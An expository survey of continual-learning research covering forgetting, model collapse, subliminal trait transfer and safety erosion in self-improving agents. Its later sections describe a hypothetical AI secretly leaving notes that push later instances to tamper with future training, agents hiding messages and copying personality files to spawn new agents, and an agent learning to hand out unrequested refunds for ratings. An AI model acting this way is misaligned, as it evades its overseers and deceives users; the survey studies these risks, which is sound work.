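*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how often each part of the model learns. The paper argues that a standard language model updates at only two speeds. The attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in the context window to one another, responds to each new token at once. The feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the knowledge from pretraining, never change after training ends. The paper compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

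One design replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A fast block might update every 16 tokens and a slow one every 4,096. At the end of its interval, a block makes one update based on its errors over the whole interval. When new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, the slower block also sets the fast block's starting values, so the fast block can regain lost knowledge.

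A slow block's update also averages over more data, so a short run of unusual data has less influence. But this protection is temporary. If users stop asking about a subject for many of the slowest block's update intervals, the new data does no more to preserve knowledge of that subject in the slowest block than in the fast ones.

Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for their model, Hope, on learning new languages, learning new classes one after another, and answering questions about new documents. The extra computation should be moderate, because only the blocks due for an update change at any time. A developer could start from an existing model's weights instead of pretraining from scratch. A related optimiser, which also keeps memories that update at two speeds, may be too slow for larger networks.

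### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method affects how much a model forgets, even without any special measure to prevent forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods using the same questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

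Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but reinforcement learning hardly changed the scores on old tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the difference.

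They found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and π(y | x) is the trained model's, the divergence is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

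summed over possible answers y and averaged over questions from the new task. It is zero when the two models answer identically. A developer can calculate it without any data from old tasks.

To test this thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a tiny network that had to match odd handwritten digits with any odd digit and even ones with any even digit. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when they counted important weights more heavily, as EWC does. This may help explain EWC's limits, since weights can move a long way without changing the model's behaviour.

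A made-up example shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Shown a 4, the network answers "4" with probability 0.5, "0" with probability 0.05, another even digit with probability 0.25 and an odd digit with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer. If it removes the odd answers and keeps the even ones in proportion, "4" rises to 0.625 and "0" to 0.0625. The divergence of the new answers from the old, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log(1/0.8), about 0.22. If the network is instead trained to imitate a supplied answer of "0" for every even digit, all the probability moves to "0". That answer is just as correct, but the divergence is log(1/0.05), about 3.0. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the reverse of the divergence in the formula above, and it predicted forgetting almost as well. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong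 reward ends at the policy with the smallest such divergence among those that are always right.

Two further experiments support this account. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the answers for supervised fine-tuning to minimise the divergence, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also found that learning from the model's own outputs protected old skills, rather than learning from wrong answers, as other researchers had proposed. Training a language model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding wrong answers to imitation training didn't help.

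In the language models, the curve based on divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task should damage others. They haven't tested the relationship on frontier models, and their experiments cover only one round of training on one task. Composer learns mostly from its own edits, which should limit the damage from each update. But each round starts from the result of the last, so many small steps could still carry the model far from the original.

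### Learning from examples without imitating them

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a company often has only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to learn from such examples while keeping the advantage of training on the model's own outputs. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question together with an expert's answer, and the student receives only the question. The student generates its own answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The hints in OpenClaw-RL work similarly, but they come from users' complaints.

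The method depends on how well a model can use an example in its context. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% when it saw the expert's answer. The model that sees the answer serves as the teacher, and it also diverged less from the original model than a model trained by imitation did (0.68 compared with 1.26).

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a single model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, but with imitation, its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. In a separate experiment, they taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which had happened after its original training. The model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation and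 80% after imitation. On questions that needed the same facts indirectly, such as which countries required aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

Imitation can also weaken a behavior that the training examples don't show. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Imitation shortened its responses from an average of 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened them only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

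The method takes about four times as long as imitation and uses about 2.5 times the computation. It did worse than imitation on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak to learn from the example in its context, but it beat imitation by four points at 7 billion weights and seven at 14 billion. The student still loses some old abilities, and it can pick up odd phrases from the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even when there is no text. The method also has trouble with large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it has never done so. All the examples were expert answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on users' conversations, which vary in quality.

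### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model decide what to train on. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program fine-tunes the model on that text, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The model receives a reward if the self-edit improved its answers, so over many passages it learns to write more useful self-edits. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, but SEAL limits it to training data and settings for a fixed procedure.

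After training on single passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when the training data also included statements the model wrote before SEAL training, and to 47.0% when it included statements the model wrote after SEAL training. With statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1, accuracy was 46.3%.

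SEAL's best-known result concerns puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Here the self-edit selects how to transform the example grids to create more data, and settings such as the number of training rounds. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the test puzzles from examples in its context, 20% with self-edits it hadn't practised writing, and 72.5% with SEAL. The last figure represents 29 successes in 40 attempts, five at each of eight test puzzles. But Zweiger and colleagues had selected the 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles because this model could solve them with the best settings known from earlier work, which succeeded every time. The experiment therefore measures how often the model chose suitable settings for puzzles it was already known to be able to solve, and gives little indication of how many ARC puzzles such a model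 could solve.

Zweiger and colleagues updated a model with SEAL on eight passages in sequence, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL includes nothing to prevent forgetting, so this result is a baseline for other methods to improve on. SEAL updates the model through LoRA, so the result also shows that small added tables don't prevent forgetting by themselves. Computing the reward is slow, because testing one self-edit means training and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

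### Longer sequences

A model that updates every five hours, like Composer, would exceed SEAL's eight updates in less than two days, and the self-distillation experiment had only three stages. A method that loses 0.3 points per update looks almost perfect over three updates but would lose 30 points over a hundred if the losses added up.

Benchmarks from 2026 use longer and more varied sequences, but several focus on agents that learn through text while their weights stay frozen. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tests whether the order of an agent's experience matters. It first measures which tasks help or hinder one another when used as examples in a model's context. It then gives agents histories of mostly helpful or mostly unhelpful tasks and measures both learning and forgetting. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) adapts backward transfer to such agents. It compares an agent's performance on a task using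 its memory from just after that task with its performance using its memory from several updates later.

Agents that adapt mainly through stored notes and tools can forget too. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the same conflict between stability and plasticity in these systems. If an agent rewrites a skill file to suit this week's jobs, it can delete a line that last month's jobs needed. These benchmarks can detect such losses, but good results on them wouldn't show that a model can keep its abilities through hundreds of changes to its weights.

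### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning anything new. This is separate from forgetting, and either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model might remember all its old tasks but be unable to learn the next one.

Training on a new task can leave a unit in a network unable to learn. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one such unit outputs max(0, w), and the losses on tasks A and B are the squared distances of this output from 1 and −1. After training on A, w is 1. Training on B pushes w down, and the last step may carry it slightly below zero, say to −0.1. The output is now 0 and small changes in w don't affect it, so the gradient is also 0. If the developer returns to task A, training can't change w. A large network can lose some units this way without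 obvious harm, but the number lost can grow over a long series of tasks.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, published the best-known demonstration that networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, in *Nature* in 2024. In their earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), they trained networks on thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that plasticity declined severely. Their proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adjusts weights in the ordinary way but also occasionally gives a few selected units new random weights. It maintained plasticity in the image experiments and in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning.

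Linear networks, whose units have no such bend, don't seem to have this problem, according to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), but they can represent only simple relationships. Resetting a unit also risks erasing something useful. The remedies for forgetting may even make plasticity worse, since EWC adds another set of weights that training should avoid changing after each task. Experiments on image classifiers trained from random weights are also limited evidence about extensively pretrained language models.

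### When there are no separate tasks

Most of these methods rely on someone knowing when one task ends and another begins. EWC has to save the weights and calculate their importance when a task ends. Separate LoRA additions need a label for each task. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, knowing the task improved backward transfer with ordinary replay from −45.4 to −3.5. The broadband company's assistant has no such labels. Customers ask about routers, bills and house moves in any order, and a new router model replaces an old one over several months.

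Replay handles this better, because a system can keep a sample of everything it encounters. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that used replay in reinforcement learning without task boundaries. But when other agents also learn, stored experience goes out of date. A record of a negotiation shows how a partner responded to an earlier version of the model, and both may behave differently now. Training on that record could preserve a skill that no longer works. Developers can keep frozen copies of old opponents for the model to practise against, as in AlphaStar's league, but they can't do this with customers.

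Interaction also makes forgetting harder to measure. Backward transfer is a valid measure only if task i stays the same between tests. If a model's win rate against a partner falls from 60% to 45%, the model may have forgotten something or the partner may have improved. Researchers can tell which only by testing the model against a saved copy of the partner.

A system's mistakes can also change its later training data. If the broadband assistant gets worse at explaining bills, customers with billing questions may start phoning the company instead. The next round of training then contains fewer conversations about bills, so it does less to maintain the skill. Judged by the remaining conversations, the assistant could appear to improve from week to week.

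## What passes between models that learn from one another's output?

Theory and experiments both show that a model that trains on another model's writing can lose material that the other model rarely wrote. Some models also take on traits that the writing never mentions, though only under certain conditions. The case that goals can spread between agents that share a memory is so far mostly theoretical.

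### How variety disappears

In model collapse, models get worse over generations as each trains on data its predecessors generated. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. Early on, a model loses rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

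The simplest example is a model that consists only of a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean and a variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round draws n samples from the current curve, discards all earlier data and fits a new curve to the samples. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from, so their squared distances from that average add up to an expected (n − 1)σ², not nσ². Dividing by n gives

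expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

and after k rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k · σ². With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ². Shumailov and colleagues use this correction and prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96%. With n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%. Without the correction, the median is about 13%. This fits the finding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that biased estimates speed up collapse.

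Collapse can be slow when the samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that a normal distribution takes roughly n rounds to lose its variance, where n is the number of samples drawn in each round. The paper also studies a model that records only how often each word occurs, so it can never produce a word again once that word is missing from a sample. If a word appeared λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After 100 rounds, a word that appeared 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of survival, but the guaranteed chance for a word that appeared ten times is only about 10%.

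Sampling is only one source of error. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve has to represent two separate groups. The training procedure can also introduce errors, which later generations learn.

Shumailov and colleagues trained Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage on English church towers, the fifth-generation model continued it by describing something translated into more than 100 languages. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round left only minor damage.

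Beam search, the method used to generate the text, probably added to the narrowing. It looks for highly likely continuations, so it produces less varied text than drawing at random from the model's probabilities.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's data replaces what came before. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation. When the researchers added the generated stories to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here just means the data at the start.)

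They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Suppose the first model's squared error is 1. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, every round adds 1 to the error. If the data accumulates instead, the output added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

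| What the model in round i trains on | Error added in round i | Total error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The last model's output, always the same amount | 1 | 100 |
| The last model's output, i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1/i² | 1.6 |

The middle row shows that a larger dataset slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Details can also be lost even when the average error stays within a limit. In a test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost features such as glasses.

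Researchers have since disagreed about whether accumulation solves the problem, partly because they define collapse differently. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe an image experiment in which error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that found collapse even when real and generated data were mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much generated data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

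Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic predictions about model collapse mostly depend on developers deleting old data, which they have no reason to do, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough to stop collapse, but that enough human data can. How much is needed remains an open question.

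### Who learns from whom

Most of this research is about one model learning from its own output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) considers several models that repeatedly train on one another's output. The paper counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. A stable source is one that never changes, such as an archive of human text or a frozen model.

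Suppose model A learns only from its own output, and model B learns from both A and a human archive. Model C learns from the archive and a frozen model, and model D learns only from C. A collapses because nothing corrects its errors. B collapses too, because A keeps supplying it with worsening data. C and D do not collapse, although D never sees human text directly. Access to good data is therefore not enough if a model also keeps learning from a source whose output no longer reflects that data. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of standard statistical methods, and they assume that all the models are meant to learn the same thing. A developer who recognised A's output as poor could filter it out of B's training data.

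Learning from other models has benefits too. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, gave each model some private data and trained it on text the others published. The models learned concepts missing from their own data, but they also became more alike on the tasks they shared.

Cursor's Composer and the model in *Absolute Zero* also learn from their own output, but training reinforces only some of it, based on users' reactions for Composer and on checks by a Python interpreter for *Absolute Zero*. This feedback adds information that the model's own samples lack. Training this way can still reduce variety, because a correct but unusual answer that the model never produces can't be rewarded.

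### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model then trained on the lists without seeing the instruction. In one test with an owl-loving teacher, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, up from about 12% before training. Misaligned teachers also passed on harmful tendencies in this way, and traits could pass through computer code as well as numbers. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

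A theorem in the same paper explains why a shared starting point should matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights, θ + d. For any given input, let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes its weights by

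Δθ = η · JᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The step's component in the teacher's direction is proportional to d · Δθ = η · |Jd|², which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from it, and usually moves it closer. Since the same weights affect answers about numbers and answers about animals, learning the numbers can change both. If the models started from different weights, d is large and the approximation fails.

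The theorem doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour. It also assumes that the teacher's weights differ from the student's, but instructing the teacher to love owls doesn't change its weights. The theorem therefore only partly explains the animal experiments.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust the effect is. They trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers, mainly using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the rank of the LoRA addition (the width of its two thin tables). The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also didn't appear in Llama 3.1.

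The system prompt mattered just as much. The table shows the percentage of answers containing "wolf" after training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Qwen's baseline was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
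| No prompt | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The large effects occurred only when training and testing used the same named prompt. Nief and colleagues then switched on the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, which restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. The students had apparently learned to associate the preference with a word present throughout training. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that found the signal depends on the few positions where the teacher and an ordinary copy would choose different digits. Leaving those positions out of training removed the effect.

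Subliminal learning could still be harmful, even though these findings make it look fragile. An assistant that a company updates through LoRA would usually have the same system prompt in training and in use, which is the condition that favours transfer. Cloud and colleagues also found strong and consistent effects using OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same limits apply there. Copies of one model that learn from one another share a starting point, and a filter that checks only the meaning of their text would not remove the signal.

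### Goals that spread through a shared memory

Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that goals could spread through a population of AI agents the way ideas spread among people. His example is an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing of consequence, but once in a while it leaves a note in a memory bank that later instances read, urging them to act on the concern in secret. After enough notes, the occasional objection becomes a lasting goal, and the agents might covertly tamper with the training of future models.

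The argument starts from the premise that some instances sometimes have long-term goals that involve gaining influence. An instance with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, because later instances that share the goal will help achieve it, whereas a taste for short sentences gives no such reason. Goals of this kind should therefore spread more than others, and Mallen considers many of them dangerous. The developer's tests before release could miss these goals, because they would be rare or absent then.

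The premise is plausible if a system runs in enough different situations, since only a few instances need to want to spread a goal. Agents already share lasting text, as SkillClaw's users do. The argument is weaker in assuming that these instances would succeed. Suppose later sessions read each note 200 times, and one reader in 100 adopts the goal and writes a similar note. Each note then leads to two more, and after ten rounds there are about a thousand. If only one reader in 500 adopts the goal, each note leads to 0.4 others on average and the goal dies out. Whether a goal spreads therefore depends on how many instances read each note and how many of them are persuaded, as well as on the motive to write notes.

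Ordinary knowledge can spread because it is useful, even if no model is trying to spread it. In a system like SkillClaw, which keeps a revised skill only if it does better on tasks, a note that only promotes a goal would probably be rejected, but it could be kept as part of a skill that also contains a useful procedure.

Not every long-term goal that involves seeking influence is harmful. Mallen accepts that the agents' motives in his example might be justifiable. The danger there is largely that they secretly act against their developer.

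The closest real cases involve people as intermediaries. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuade users to start them up in new chats and to post text online that helps others do the same. The post notes that in known cases where a model tried to influence other models' training data, it was playing a character that valued its own survival or replication. This fits Mallen's argument but is weak evidence, because people are more likely to notice and report a character that tries to spread than one that doesn't. Redwood Research's post calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear concrete examples.

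### Readable notes and opaque memories

The form of a shared memory affects how easily a goal could spread unnoticed. If the memory is a text file, a developer can search it for suspicious instructions, delete them and find out which sessions read them. But text files are also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them. It wouldn't need to steal model weights, which are large and usually well guarded.

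Some memories instead store numbers that only the model can interpret. These are harder to move to another model, but a developer can't read them for signs of a new goal. According to the post, opaque memories shared by many instances are more worrying than copied personality files. Text isn't fully transparent either. Agents could hide messages in ordinary wording, and the experiments with numbers suggest that text can carry a trait even without a deliberate message.

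Updates to shared weights are also opaque, but how well they could pass on a goal depends on the training. If a company trains a model to imitate its agents' past conversations, whatever the agents wrote can influence later versions. With RL from human feedback, an agent can't simply write down a message for its successors, because people's ratings decide which behaviour to reinforce. Mallen points out that the agent would already have to be manipulating its training, perhaps together with other instances, and that even then it might not be able to pass on anything specific. Reward-based updates like Composer's therefore seem less effective at passing on goals than a shared notebook.

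### Must an isolated society of agents become unsafe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no society of AI agents can simultaneously keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from human correction and stay as safe as it was at the start. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

Their model represents safety as a probability distribution π* over possible outputs, with nearly all the probability on a safe set. In round t, the agents generate N outputs from their combined distribution P_t, and each agent then trains only on those outputs. The divergence KL(π* ‖ P_t) measures how much safety has been lost. Isolation means that the agents' next state depends only on their current state and chance, with no new information about π*.

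The first of the argument's two parts uses a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, which implies that an isolated system can't gain information about π*. But the theorem allows the amount of information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety declines. It also applies only if π* is uncertain, whereas the rest of the paper treats π* as a fixed standard. A system's mutual information with something fixed is zero from the start and can't fall.

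The second part resembles model collapse. If a kind of safe output has a probability of about 1/N, there is a good chance that none of the N samples will include it. Wang and colleagues then assume that when neither an output nor anything similar appears in the sample, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term. The argument therefore assumes most of the decline it is meant to establish. A real model might keep refusing dangerous requests even when the sample contains no refusals, because other training supports that behaviour.

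The measure of safety is also questionable. Suppose the ideal is to give two harmless replies equally often. A system that gives one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time has a divergence of about 1.6. A second system that gives each harmless reply 40% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.2. The measure rates the second system as safer because it penalises lost variety more heavily than harmful replies.

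The abstract calls the combination impossible, but the final corollary is weaker. It states that isolated systems "typically" become less safe, and only if parts of the safe set have already become rare. The mathematics doesn't rule out an isolated society that keeps a frozen copy of its original model to check new training data. It would take experiments to find out whether such a check works in practice.

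The paper's examples from Moltbook include agents that joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and agents that went along with a post about destroying human civilisation. These are selected conversations, and the paper doesn't report how common they were or whether they became more frequent. Moltbook's agents also have human owners who can instruct them, so the network isn't isolated from human influence.

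Wang and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of self-improvement on two systems built from Qwen3-8B, one using reinforcement learning and the other shared memory. With reinforcement learning, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards succeeded increasingly often, and the average harmfulness of its answers to these attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The system with shared memory resisted attacks better but lost more accuracy on a test of truthfulness. Both small systems declined, but the experiment didn't compare them with matching systems that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

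## Does a model stay safe as it keeps learning?

Safety training can wear off as a model learns other things, even if the new material is harmless. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, protect private information and admit what they don't know. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that these behaviors are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so a model that can forget French can also forget its safety training. If an agent learns only through notes, its weights don't change, but the notes can still lead it to do things it would otherwise have refused.

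### Harmless examples and narrow bad ones

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. A 2024 paper from the same group, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, suggests that this happens because safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. If a model refuses because it has learned to open with "I can't help with that", later training can undo the refusal just by making that opening less likely, since the rest of the reply then follows the usual helpful pattern.

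In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended.

Researchers have since found more side effects of this kind. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness made models worse at judging what private information is appropriate to share in a given setting. It also cites a study in which adjusting a model's internal activity for an unrelated purpose made its safeguards easier to bypass. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that emergent misalignment has many unexpected triggers.

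In all these experiments, people chose what the model learned from, whereas a self-evolving agent gathers its own material, often without human review. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that this creates a different kind of risk, because adaptation itself can change how safe a system is. Researchers then have to trace how an influence carries from one update to the next, as well as judge individual answers and actions.

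### Agents that train themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself "misevolution". They looked for them in the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers).

The tests of changes to the weights used the models from *Absolute Zero*, which trained on programming exercises they had generated themselves. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, SALAD-Bench more than 21,000, and RedCode-Gen 160 requests for malicious code. The table shows percentages before and after self-training.

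| Model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Chance could explain part of a 4.5-point fall on HarmBench because the benchmark is small. SALAD-Bench is too large for that, and all four models got worse on it. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterward. When Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training and tested the two smaller models every ten steps, the models' safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

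These models started with little safety training. The two Base models came straight from pretraining, and all four gave unsafe answers to about a third of HarmBench's requests before this training. The results are therefore better evidence about the caution a model incidentally picks up from pretraining text than about safeguards a developer has built in. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is more relevant to released products because it is a finished chat model. It also behaved less safely after training on planning tasks that a language model had generated.

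The self-made exercises contained nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning had caused the drop in safety, Shao and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the smaller coding model to imitate all the correct solutions from the self-play. Its rate of safe answers on HarmBench fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suspect that pressure to do well on tasks, rather than bad data, makes the model less safe. The gap between the two methods fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original behaviour. Many of the solutions came from later versions of the model, so the fresh copy was partly imitating a model that answered differently.

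Another experiment used an agent that operates a computer through its screen and practises on increasingly difficult tasks. After practice, it carried out unsafe actions in 55.3% of the tests, up from 39.5%. Some of this rise may reflect greater skill. The agent's success at ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent that can't find the right menu can't finish a harmful task either. But its refusals also disappeared. The original agent declined a request to put a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers, but after practice it opened an image editor and started work. It had also stopped avoiding phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

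### Agents that remember what worked

The largest fall in refusals came without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 real software problems three times and wrote notes on the strategies that succeeded. The notes raised its success rate on such problems from 46% to 60%. With the notes in its context, the agent refused 87 of RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious code (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%) before it had them. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

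When the agent was given the notes, its standing instructions also changed. They had described it only as a helpful coding assistant, and now they also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Testing an agent with the same encouragement and a page of irrelevant notes would have shown how much the content of the memory mattered. Another experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that the set-up can matter a good deal. Before any learning, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the same requests in a test of memory and 36.3% in a test of workflows. In the memory test, adding memory still cut refusals from 46.3% to 11.9%.

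An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with a language model playing the customers and rating the replies. The service agent stored each rating with the action it had taken, and was given ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred from its records that refunds earn high ratings, and began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. This single incident apparently caused the sudden decline, whereas safety declined gradually in self-training.

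To compare more models, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures. In one service case, the customer asks only what the exchange policy is, but the memories show that refunds have nearly always pleased people. In one run, Gemini-2.5-Pro made a bad choice in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. None of the seven models made a bad choice without memories. In a medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Claude-4-Sonnet told the user to call emergency services and explained that saving a life mattered more than the poor ratings such advice had received.

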